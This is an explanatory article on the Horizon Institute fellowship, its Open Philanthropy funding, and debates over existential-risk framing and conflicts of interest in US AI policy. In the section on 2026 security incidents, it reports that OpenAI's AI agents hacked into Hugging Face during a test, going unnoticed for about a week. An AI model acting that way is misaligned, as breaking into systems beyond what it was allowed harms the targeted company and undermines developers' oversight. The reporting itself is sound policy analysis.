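# The debate over Horizon fellowships and effective-altruism funding of AI policy staff

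## What the Horizon fellowship is and who pays for it

The Horizon Institute for Public Service is a nonprofit in Washington, DC, that trains specialists in artificial intelligence and biotechnology and pays them while they work in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Its first funding came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker close to the effective altruism movement. Since October 2023, critics have said that this arrangement lets one philanthropic network shape AI policy from inside government and draws attention away from harms that AI already causes. Horizon and its backers respond that Washington has long relied on such fellowships, and that fellows work for their host offices, not for a donor.

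### Origins

Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to try to work out how to do the most good with their money or time. This led some to support cheap health programs in poor countries and others to focus on dangers that could kill a large part of humanity, above all engineered pandemics and advanced AI.

Open Philanthropy came out of the same circle. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, set up a foundation called Good Ventures in 2011, according to InfluenceWatch, a conservative watchdog site. Good Ventures worked closely with GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Open Philanthropy grew from their joint work. Inside Philanthropy's *Open Philanthropy Project* dates its start to 2014 and its independence to 2017. It took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Open Philanthropy mostly recommends grants, and other bodies pay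 them. Its *Governance* page lists Good Ventures, donor-advised funds and the Open Philanthropy Action Fund among the payers, and adds that Tuna and Moskovitz account for most of the grantmaking.

The fellowship began as Open Philanthropy's own program. The launch announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Apply to the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship*, said the organizers wanted applicants with "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's longtermist interests and priorities", a fit for policy work, and some expertise in emerging technology. (Longtermists give great moral weight to effects on the far future.) In an *AMA*, a question-and-answer session on the same forum, the organizers said they were especially keen on applicants who shared the funder's focus on the long-term implications of AI and biosecurity.

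Fifteen fellows started in the summer of 2022. According to the list that Open Philanthropy published, ten went to think tanks and five to government, three of them to executive agencies and two to Congress. Of the fifteen, ten worked on AI and five on biosecurity.

Remco Zwetsloot and Joan Gass founded Horizon in 2022 to take over the program. In Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), the investigation that began the public dispute, Open Philanthropy spokesperson Mike Levine said the Horizon team first ran the fellowship as consultants, until they had a legal entity that could pay salaries. He said that even during that period Open Philanthropy took no active part in screening, training or placing fellows. Horizon began full operations in 2023, according to fundsforNGOs' *Horizon Institute for Public Service* (2026).

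### From application to desk

Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reproduces Horizon's call for its 2027 cohort. Applicants answer written questions, attend interviews, supply references and do a short paid work test. Horizon asks for demonstrated expertise in a technology, which can come from a job, a degree or serious self-study, and does not require policy experience. The announcement at the program's launch included a criterion about long-term risk, but the 2027 call does not.

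Selected fellows then train part-time and remotely from January to March, so they can keep a job or finish a degree. The training lasts ten weeks, according to a 2026 notice from the Horizon Institute for Public Service. It covers how the federal government works, how to write memos and how to analyze policy, and it ends with a weekend in Washington where fellows meet people who work in policy.

Matching follows in April and May. Fellows choose which host organizations to approach, and the hosts decide whether to accept them. Horizon makes introductions, comments on applications and helps fellows prepare for interviews. In the program's first years, anyone who found no host within the matching period left the program, according to Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship*. Horizon reports a matching rate of nearly 100 percent, and most fellows receive more than one offer. Horizon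 thus decides who enters the pool and has some influence, through its introductions, on whom fellows meet, but it does not assign them to hosts.

Once the placement starts, Horizon pays fellows' salaries, and their work is "fully supervised and directed by their host organization", according to the call. Junior fellows may go only to think tanks. Their first term is six months, other fellows' is twelve, and a second term is possible.

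Annual pay for junior fellows has risen from $70,000 in the program's early days to $78,000 for 2027, and pay for fellows has risen from $105,000 to $130,000. A new senior grade, for people with about twelve or more years of experience, starts at $190,000. Everyone also receives $17,000 in place of benefits, $3,000 for professional development and up to $3,000 for moving to Washington.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service has placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and has another 35 in training or placement during 2026, its largest cohort so far, according to its 2026 job advertisement *Senior Program Associate*. Past hosts include the Departments of Commerce and State, the defense research agency DARPA, the Senate Commerce Committee, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the Carnegie Endowment and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation. Horizon also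 runs a faster track, the AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which places experienced people in executive branch offices.

The placement is meant to start a career in policy. Horizon says that over 90 percent of its alumni went on to full-time jobs in policy and government. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an earlier assessment by a charity evaluator, put the figure at 100 percent of those who had finished by then. Any influence the program has therefore continues after the year or two that Horizon pays for.

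### The money

In January 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $2,869,940 for the first cohort, and Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* records the same sum. The money went to individual fellows, some of their hosts, and the cost of running the program. Horizon's accounts do not include it, so it is additional to the figures that follow.

The fullest public list of Horizon's funders is Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, compiled from the funders' tax filings. It lists $30.1 million from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024.

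| Funder | Amount | Share of the list |
|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures | $11,837,990 | 39.4% |
| National Philanthropic Trust | $7,527,232 | 25.0% |
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | $6,451,344 | 21.5% |
| Vanguard Charitable | $3,398,603 | 11.3% |
| Daffy Charitable Fund | $300,000 | 1.0% |
| Six others, including the Open Philanthropy Action Fund ($100,000) | $559,741 | 1.9% |

That total is too high. Horizon's Form 990s, the annual returns US charities file, show revenue of $11.9 million in 2022, $4.4 million in 2023 and $13.1 million in 2024, according to Siviq's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Nearly $1 million of that $29.4 million was investment income, according to the yearly breakdowns from Cause IQ's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* and Grantable. Donors therefore gave Horizon at most about $28.4 million, some $1.6 million less than the list shows.

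Only the Silicon Valley Community Foundation's entry, which Grantable dates to 2022, does not fit. Horizon's contributions that year came to $11,937,990, exactly the sum of Good Ventures' $11,837,990 gift and the Action Fund's $100,000. A charity of this type must also report how much its large private donors gave beyond 2 percent of its total support. Horizon reported $11,599,230, exactly the excess that Good Ventures' gift alone would produce. Good Ventures' money therefore reached Horizon in 2022, although Grantable files it under 2023. Good Ventures Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation* gives its accounting year as July 2022 to June 2023, which probably explains the later date.

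Another $6.5 million therefore does not fit into 2022 or the later years. Horizon received only $3.9 million in contributions in 2023, and most of what it received in 2024 came from other named donors. Part of the sum may have gone to Horizon and the rest elsewhere, or the compilation may contain an error.

With the Silicon Valley entry included, Good Ventures gave 39 percent and the sponsors of donor-advised funds gave 59 percent. Without it, Good Ventures gave about 50 percent and the sponsors about 48 percent. A donor-advised fund is a charitable account whose sponsor is listed as the giver in tax filings, which need not name the person who provided the money. National Philanthropic Trust, Vanguard Charitable and Daffy are all such sponsors.

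Some of the donor-advised money can plausibly be traced to Open Philanthropy. LittleSis' *Open Philanthropy Project and Silicon Valley Community Foundation have/had a hierarchical relationship* quotes Open Philanthropy's statement that it typically recommended grants to a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, with money mainly from Tuna and Moskovitz. But the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which began with money from the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn and also supports work on humanity's long-term survival, keeps a fund there too, so the foundation's name alone does not identify the donor. The filings contain even less evidence about who gave the $10.9 million that came through National Philanthropic Trust and Vanguard Charitable in 2024.

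The records show that at least 40 percent of the money on the list came from Open Philanthropy, counting the $11.9 million that Good Ventures and the Action Fund gave together. The share rises to 61 percent if the Silicon Valley money was also Open Philanthropy's, and to 98 percent if all the donor-advised money was. Any single percentage for the whole period is therefore a guess.

Open Philanthropy's affiliates supplied all of the contributions Horizon received in its first year. Horizon spent $9.7 million from its founding to the end of 2024, less than Good Ventures had given it at the start. It ended 2024 with $20 million in assets, enough for nearly four years of spending at that year's rate. Horizon says it takes no money from governments or corporations, according to fundsforNGOs.

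### What lets an outsider pay

Federal law generally bars executive branch employees from taking outside pay for their government work, so a fellow paid by a nonprofit needs an exception. Politico says the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 provides one for fellows both on Capitol Hill and in federal agencies.

This account is sound for the agencies. The Act allows an agency to borrow an employee from a state government, a university or certain nonprofits for up to two years, with a possible extension, while the home employer keeps paying some or all of the salary. To qualify, a nonprofit must provide research, education, advice or similar services to governments or universities as one of its main functions. Horizon may not always be the home employer. Cause IQ lists "fellowship grants" from Horizon of $543,982 to the Federation of American Scientists and $240,000 to the TechCongress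 Foundation, which suggests that other nonprofits have paid some of the fellows' salaries.

The attribution looks mistaken for Congress. The Act's definition of a federal agency covers the executive departments and a few legislative bodies, such as the Library of Congress, but does not name members' offices or committees. These offices and committees accept outside-paid fellows under the rules of their own chambers.

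The ethics rules depend on where the fellow works. In an agency, the criminal conflict-of-interest statute covers a borrowed employee, who may not take part in a matter that would affect their own finances or their employer's. In the Senate, Rule 41 requires anyone who works full-time for an office for more than 90 days in a year without government pay to agree in writing to the Senate's code of conduct. The supervisor must also report to the Ethics Committee who pays the fellow and how much. House guidance is that offices may host fellows from educational programs but should not give them duties that would benefit the sponsor in any way other than by educating the fellow. None of these rules applies at a think tank, where fellows are bound only by the institution's own policies.

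All these rules look to the employer or sponsor. On a plain reading that is Horizon, and not the donors who stand behind it.

### Where fellows sat in October 2023

Politico counted more than a dozen fellows across Washington. Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, three senators it called Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's top lieutenants on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed with Josh Hawley that companies be required to get a government license to develop advanced AI. Blumenthal's fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Current and former fellows also worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, for the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee, and at think tanks such as RAND and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

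It is harder to tell from the article how much these people shaped policy. Photographs show Rounds's and Heinrich's fellows at a closed Senate forum on AI that September, and Open Philanthropy had told applicants that congressional fellows would draft legislation and educate members. The offices described more modest roles. Young's said that its fellow worked on biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy. Heinrich's said that senior aides supervised its fellow throughout. An aide at the Senate Commerce Committee said that its fellow, whom the committee had since hired, had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, a law on semiconductors and research. Rounds's office did not respond. Blumenthal's was the only office where a fellow's placement clearly overlapped with a policy that worried the critics, the licensing plan, and it would not say whether the fellow was working on it.

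## Whether a focus on existential risk crowds out present harms

The researchers who object most strongly to Horizon's role in Congress study harms that AI systems already cause. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, was one of the main critics in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. She called the network's concern with speculative dangers "almost like a caricature of the reality that we're experiencing" and wanted lawmakers to deal with bias, misinformation, threats to copyright and the loss of privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the focus on catastrophe "speculative science fiction". He asked how likely these events were and what the claims were based on.

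Critics could point to documented harms. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, writing in Scientific American in 2023, listed wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft through management software, and discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care. Janet Haven, who led the research institute Data & Society, wrote in a statement to the Senate's AI Insight Forum that politicians who tried to prevent nuclear war knew what the bombs did to people and cities, while nobody has comparable evidence about AI. Haven accepted that a doomsday scenario is a risk, but denied that it warrants lawmakers' undivided attention.

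Applied to Horizon, the argument is that Congress has little attention to give to technology and may act only once, and that staff and experts funded by Open Philanthropy direct that attention to existential risk, so rules on present harms lose out. In September 2023, several civil-society groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union and Public Citizen, held a briefing on Capitol Hill about AI and civil rights, which Senator Cory Booker attended. Raji thought this loose alliance had far less money than the effective altruists and was much less coordinated.

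Later critics have changed the argument somewhat. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) still argues that resources are limited, so the more urgent harms should come first. *The AGI Mythology* (2025), from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argues that warnings of extinction help AI companies by making the technology look more powerful than it is and by encouraging an arms race with China. This argument does not depend on the legislative calendar. The institute also argues that the warnings have reduced policy debate to a choice between speeding AI up and slowing it down. It cites a 2025 paper by Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, who complained that AI testing focuses too much on broad claims of general intelligence and neglects real-world performance.

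### Does Congress get only one chance?

Venkatasubramanian told Politico that people in the field felt they had "one shot" before Congress stopped paying attention. RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, replied that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks while they consider AI's other effects. His answer is fair for RAND, which can hire more researchers when it wins another grant, but it does not address the point about Congress, which cannot add committee days or senior aides so easily.

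Attention is certainly scarce in Congress. Irwin (2026), in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer*, reported that apparently no House member had a personal office aide who worked only on AI. Most aides who handle AI also cover several other subjects, and they get their technical knowledge from committee staff. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation says in Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* that aides come to him knowing only that their boss wants to do something on AI. In such an office, one well-informed fellow could have a large effect on what a member hears.

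Venkatasubramanian's prediction that Congress would act once and then lose interest looks weaker. A Senate Judiciary subcommittee held six hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. In 2025 Congress fought over a ten-year ban on state AI rules, and in 2026 members proposed bills on chatbots, incident reports and emergency shutdown. The prediction could still be right if Congress passes one large statute and then stops. The most ambitious draft of 2026, the Great American AI Act, is nearly 270 pages long and is about frontier models, the most advanced AI systems.

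### What fellows worked on

Concern about existential risk reached the senators who led on AI. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) records that in 2024 Schumer, Rounds, Heinrich and Young called for an assessment of how likely artificial general intelligence (usually meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks) is and how great its risks would be. They wanted a policy framework based on that assessment. Three of the four had a Horizon fellow in 2023, although Young's worked on biosecurity.

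It is hard to credit the fellows with lawmakers' concern about existential risk. Senators were hearing about such risks from many people, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had signed a public call to pause advanced AI and testified before the Judiciary subcommittee. After RAND's Jeff Alstott and others testified in September 2023, Senator Mitt Romney said they had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul", which suggests he was already afraid. An anonymous AI and biosecurity researcher quoted in *DC vs. Silicon Valley* thought that sheer repetition was pushing lawmakers toward existential risk. If so, the fellows were only one of many groups repeating the message.

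Some fellows worked on quite different things. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, mentioned equity audits of AI tools, technology infrastructure in Africa and biotechnology research in Russia. Another fellow helped run the Department of Health and Human Services' program to provide free home COVID tests and masks, in a new office that might otherwise have struggled to find staff.

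Zwetsloot chose these four examples himself, a month after the Politico article, so they are a poor sample. They show that fellows can work outside existential risk, but not how many do. Only the equity audits clearly belong among the harms that Raji listed. The COVID program and the Russian research are close to biosecurity, which Open Philanthropy also supports because it fears catastrophe. The host offices' accounts, which mention semiconductor law and biosecurity, deserve similar caution, because an office under press scrutiny has reason to play down a fellow's role. A proper test would need every fellow's assignments and a comparison with similar offices that had no fellow.

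### Experiments on the public

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of catastrophe makes ordinary people care less about present harms. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

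Participants in three groups read five headlines, each with a short introductory text. The headlines were about existential risks for one group, immediate risks for another and the benefits of AI for the third. A control group read no headlines. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone consistent across groups. Across the studies, participants rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was, and how large its impact would be.

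The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points respectively, though the second increase is not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

One result did point toward existential risk distracting from present harms. In the second study, the existential headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, narrowly missing significance after correction (p = 0.051). The larger third study instead found a rise of 0.11 points, well within the range of chance. Its reported p-value implies a 95 percent interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall as large as the one in the second study.

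This is good evidence about individuals, but legislators are in a different position. A survey participant can rate both kinds of risk highly, whereas a committee chair with one free hearing date has to choose between them. Participants also saw a few headlines once, while a senator may hear from the same adviser for a year. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people see AI, draws the same distinction. It treats the experiments as evidence against a simple theory that existential risk distracts individuals from present harms, but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

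### What Congress and the states took up

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, examines each premise of the distraction argument and finds the argument largely unsupported, mainly because attention to present harms did not fall as discussion of existential risk grew, and in some cases rose. But interest in all aspects of AI grew after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, so present harms could have gained attention and still received less than they would have without the focus on existential risk.

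Two studies give a closer view because they sort official documents by the same list of risks. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) covers 684 federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026, and *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) covers the reports of 18 state AI committees.

| Risk | Federal documents that mention it | Of these, in detail | State reports that mention it |
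|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | 184 (27%) | 48 | 44% |
| Disinformation and surveillance | 130 (19%) | 50 | 50% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 (18%) | 40 | 11% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 (16%) | 48 | 16% |
| Discrimination | 87 (13%) | 37 | 61% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 (6%) | 10 | 0% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 (5%) | 7 | 44% |

In the federal counts, privacy comes up far more often than any catastrophic risk, and AI that pursues its own goals, the core of the existential-risk argument, comes up as rarely as environmental harm. These counts do not support the claim in Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that political energy "clusters around future, speculative systems".

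One comparison does favor the critics. Federal documents mention dangerous capabilities more often than discrimination, while the state reports mention discrimination far more often. A Washington network that had shifted federal priorities would produce this pattern, but so would an ordinary division of labor, since defense and weapons are federal responsibilities. The federal collection also omits most general laws that affect AI, so it may miss existing protections against discrimination. It begins two years before Horizon existed, so the totals cannot show whether anything changed when fellows arrived.

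Hung and colleagues count proposals and enacted measures together, but there is much less enacted federal law on both kinds of risk. In early 2026, Public Citizen's Tanglis and O'Grady wrote in *Generative Influence* that Congress had failed to regulate AI in any meaningful way. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 is a narrow exception that addresses a present harm. It made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Congress has not enacted the licensing regime that Blumenthal and Hawley proposed in 2023, which Raji opposed because she thought it would protect the largest companies. The GUARD Act, which would make chatbots verify users' ages, was still a proposal in mid-2026.

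The states have passed far more AI laws. Their number grew from one in 2016 to more than 131 by 2024, according to Migineishvili and colleagues, and Transformer reports that legislators in 48 states introduced 1,346 AI bills in 2026. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, was the first state law on transparency and risk management for frontier models, according to *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of AI rules. By then, the states had already passed more than a hundred other AI laws.

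If a focus on existential risk had crowded out present harms in Congress, one would expect it to have won at least some legislation of its own. Corporate lobbying is a more obvious reason why so little passed. Tanglis and O'Grady counted 3,570 people who lobbied on AI in 2025, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, and found that corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82 percent of the hiring. Those figures measure effort, not success. Still, Public Citizen, which took part in the 2023 civil-society briefing, blamed industry pressure for the lack of rules by 2026. The White House also opposed state regulation. After Congress rejected the ten-year ban on state AI rules, President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 intended to stop states from making them.

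The six Senate hearings also suggest that industry did more than existential risk to crowd out present harms. Blumenthal, who had both a Horizon fellow and a licensing plan, chaired the subcommittee that held them, so any crowding out by existential risk should be easy to find there. Two of the six dealt with journalism and election deepfakes. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, did conclude that the hearings sidelined present harms, but blamed talk of AI's enormous benefits, which came largely from industry witnesses and which senators repeated. Leach also found a widespread belief that AI is inevitable and that America must stay ahead of China. This partly supports the AI Now Institute's position on the arms race, though the witnesses Leach quotes on the subject mostly represent companies. Blumenthal himself thought superhuman AI might be only a couple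 of years away, but still dismissed the idea of a pause.

### The security incidents of 2026

In 2023 critics could distinguish fairly clearly between harms that had happened and harms that people imagined. Members of Congress now discuss the two together. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes a House roundtable in April 2026 where they discussed sensitive government data in chatbots, pornographic deepfakes, military uses of AI and fears of destruction.

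That summer OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The breach happened during a test, and OpenAI did not notice it for about a week, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026). In September ten representatives from both parties cited disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as "warning shots" and asked House leaders for immediate legislation, especially for critical infrastructure and the financial system. Trump called fears about AI a hoax that same week, and the House left for its election recess a day early.

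The breach of Hugging Face's systems was a present harm to the company. It was also a small example of AI systems acting outside the limits their developers intended, as people worried about existential risk had predicted. Haven's objection that no real-world evidence exists is therefore weaker than it was in 2023, though a break-in at one company is very far from extinction.

Some of the proposed remedies would serve both concerns. The AI Incident Reporting Act, which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced about a month before OpenAI's disclosure, would require frontier companies to report dangerous capabilities and security breaches. Irwin says it is the only bill that would have forced OpenAI to be open about the attack. Moran also co-sponsored the Kill Switch Act, which would require leading AI companies to keep the ability to shut down or throttle their models. As Irwin describes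 them, neither bill addresses the discrimination in housing and health care that Hanna and Bender wrote about in 2023.

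## Charges of covert influence and conflicts of interest

Critics' second main charge against Horizon is that Open Philanthropy used a little-known intermediary to put people into Congress while its main donor held shares in an AI company. This charge does not depend on whether existential risk crowded out other issues. It combines three claims: that the funder hides its role, that it has a stake in AI policy, and that fellows have changed policy in its favor. Evidence for one claim does not establish the others, because a funder can have a stake in policy without hiding its role or changing a bill.

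### Is the funder's role hidden?

David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman from Colorado, chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics for many years. He told Politico that paying for congressional fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to disguise the fellowships' links to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or the big AI companies. He wanted "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". He compared the arrangement to a hypothetical one in which the American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC), a pro-Israel lobbying group, used a seemingly independent foundation to fund foreign policy experts in congressional offices.

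The comparison with AIPAC is partly fair. Congressional staff know what AIPAC wants, and they would read a memo on Israel differently if they knew that AIPAC had paid its author. An aide who met a Horizon fellow in 2023 knew much less about who funded the fellow and what the funder wanted. But AIPAC lobbies for and against particular bills, whereas Open Philanthropy mainly makes grants. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, also said the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals".

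Much of the program was also public, which makes deliberate concealment unlikely. Politico learned that Senator Blumenthal's fellow had come from OpenAI by reading the fellow's biography on Horizon's website. *Want to work on US emerging tech policy*, a recruitment post on the forum LessWrong, directs readers to Horizon's pages on its past fellows, their placements and their accomplishments. Open Philanthropy had published the names of the first cohort of fellows and the grant that funded the cohort.

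The funding was harder to trace. Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked what portion of Horizon's funding still came from Open Philanthropy. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, would not say how much it had spent on the fellows since the first $3 million, because the figure was still "in flux". The tax return that names Good Ventures' $11.8 million gift covers a year that ended in June 2023 and was not due until that November, so someone who read the article in October probably could not have looked the gift up.

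The tax filings do not identify the people behind the donor-advised money of 2024. Horizon refuses corporate funding, but the policy, as fundsforNGOs describes it, does not exclude individuals who own shares in AI companies. This gap could soon matter more. *The $43 Billion Machine*, a report by the right-wing advocacy group Bull Moose Project, notes that Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. If some of that money reached a fellowship through a donor-advised fund, the fellowship could still truthfully say that it took nothing from companies.

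"Covert" is therefore too strong a word for the program, though it fairly describes part of the funding. Skaggs also asked for more than the Senate's rules require, since those rules cover only whoever pays the fellow.

The clearest case of quiet advocacy in the Politico article involved Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist rather than a Horizon fellow. In April 2023 Alstott, who later testified in the Senate, emailed a detailed licensing proposal to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organizations that eBay founder Pierre Omidyar set up. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet. RAND explained the request by saying the proposal was not yet final. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million for research on AI risks that month, though RAND says its rules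 prevent funders from influencing its analysis. The episode supports a suspicion about the wider effective-altruism network, but it is weak evidence about fellows, who work under a congressional office's supervision.

### Does the funder have a stake?

Tim Stretton, director of the congressional oversight initiative at the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, argued that congressional fellows should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests. He said they also should not draft legislation or educate lawmakers on topics where their backers could conceivably gain. "We have [the] AI [industry] inserting its staffers into Congress," he said, calling this a conflict of interest.

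The first part of Stretton's rule is very broad. Open Philanthropy has had a declared interest in AI policy for years, so the rule would bar a fellow it funded from working on the subject the office needed help with. The second part depends on whether the donors could profit. As for the phrase "its staffers", a nonprofit, not the industry, pays the fellows. The phrase is closest to accurate for the fellow in Blumenthal's office, who had just left OpenAI.

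Politico listed ties to both OpenAI and Anthropic. The OpenAI ties are older and give Moskovitz no obvious way to profit from its success. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, which Levine described as a grant for safety work and not an equity investment. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company, Asana, in 2016, which gave the investors a stake in Asana but gave Moskovitz none in OpenAI. Asana and OpenAI also shared a board member, Adam D'Angelo.

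The links to Anthropic were closer, and several have changed since.

| Person | Tie in October 2023 | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz | Had joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021 | Reportedly moved his shares into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025 |
| Luke Muehlhauser | Led Open Philanthropy's AI governance grantmaking and was one of Anthropic's four directors | Left Anthropic's board in 2024 |
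| Holden Karnofsky | Directed AI strategy at Open Philanthropy; married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and once the roommate of its chief executive, Dario Amodei | Left Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic's staff by early 2025 |
| Jason Matheny | Ran RAND, which had received over $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, and sat on the trust that helps choose Anthropic's directors | Left the trust in December 2023 |

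The formal overlaps on boards have therefore ended, but people still move easily between the two organizations, as Karnofsky did. In *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, Scribner (2026) cites Time's finding that Anthropic's early staff and funders had deep ties to effective altruism, though neither Dario nor Daniela Amodei has identified as an effective altruist.

Levine denied that Open Philanthropy, its funders or its grantees had financial motives. He said Muehlhauser held no financial interest in Anthropic despite sitting on its board, and RAND called Matheny a "financially disinterested trustee". Moskovitz pledged to put any returns from his Anthropic investment back into philanthropy. He said the investment, like his nonprofit work, was meant to address safety and security as powerful AI came to market.

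If Moskovitz keeps the pledge, he will not get richer from a law that favors Anthropic, but his foundation would still have more to give away, including to groups that work on AI policy. People who run foundations generally want that, so the pledge replaces a personal interest with an institutional one. Moskovitz's explanation makes his motives look sincere, but it also presents the company and the grants as parts of a single strategy, which is roughly what the critics allege.

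A funder may have a conflict of interest that its fellows do not share. Horizon pays according to seniority, so a fellow earns the same whether or not a bill helps Anthropic. Career prospects are a more plausible source of pressure than pay. Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology $55 million before its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021, and it has also supported RAND and the Center for a New American Security. A fellow who hopes to work at one of these organizations next may be reluctant to offend Open Philanthropy. The Georgetown center says it has complete independence over its research and recommendations, and no evidence has emerged that a fellow softened a view for this reason.

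### Who would have gained from licensing?

In 2023 the dispute over the funder's stake was mostly about licensing. Deborah Raji said only some companies could cope with a licensing regime, so it would entrench "existing monopolies". Raji expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be among the winners. Levine replied that rules for frontier models would impose costs specifically on companies with vast resources, and would give start-ups and independent researchers an advantage because they build less dangerous systems and would not need to comply. Suresh Venkatasubramanian disagreed, and said any limit on who may work on "risky" AI would favor today's leaders.

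Much depends on who needs a license. Suppose a license costs $20 million in tests, security and legal work. That is 0.2 percent of a $10 billion budget but 20 percent of a $100 million one. If every developer needs a license, Raji is clearly right. If only developers of the most advanced models need one, as Blumenthal and Hawley's plan for "advanced AI" implied, a small company with an ordinary product pays nothing and Levine has a point. But Raji's concern still applies to start-ups that want to compete with OpenAI, because they would face the full cost as soon as they tried to build a frontier model.

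The companies disagreed about licensing. Altman had urged Congress to adopt it, but Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote in June 2023 that he opposed it because it "looks like picking winners", which is close to Raji's objection.

Clark's position is hard to reconcile with the theory that Open Philanthropy's network was working for Anthropic, because several of the network's best-known experts disagreed with him and wanted licensing. Matheny recommended it to the House Science Committee and in the Washington Post, in the same year that he became an Anthropic trustee. Alstott had drafted his own plan. Paul Scharre also supported licensing, and Open Philanthropy had funded his work at the Center for a New American Security in 2020. The disagreement shows that the funder's grantees were willing to oppose the company in which its main donor had invested. It does not prove that licensing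 would have lost Anthropic money, since a company risks little by posting its views publicly.

Congress never adopted the plan, so no company gained from it, but the suspicion remains. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argues that Anthropic needs AI to remain an "effective oligopoly" unless the company's revenue keeps accelerating. Brock (2026), in *Anthropic investor Lonsdale says AI firms stoking fear to sway policy*, reported that Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, accused leading AI firms of stoking fear to sway policy. His criticism is notable because he has invested in Anthropic, one of the companies that might benefit. But a company's motive for wanting rules is weak evidence that a fellow helped it get them.

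### Export controls and Senator Banks

In November 2025, the Washington Examiner made the most specific attempt to connect fellows to a policy, in *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The policy was export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips to China. Many effective altruists support these controls because they fear that China would use the chips for military AI and do too little about safety.

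The article relies partly on profiles of two fellows that Horizon had published. One, at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, did work "supporting export controls". The other, a data scientist at the Bureau of Industry and Security, studied whether the controls could reduce combined risks from AI and biotechnology. Both received offers to continue their work in government.

These profiles show that fellows worked on a subject important to the funder's circle and that Horizon considered the work worth advertising, but they do not show that the fellows changed anything. The Bureau of Industry and Security administers export controls, so a fellow there would be expected to study them regardless of who paid the salary.

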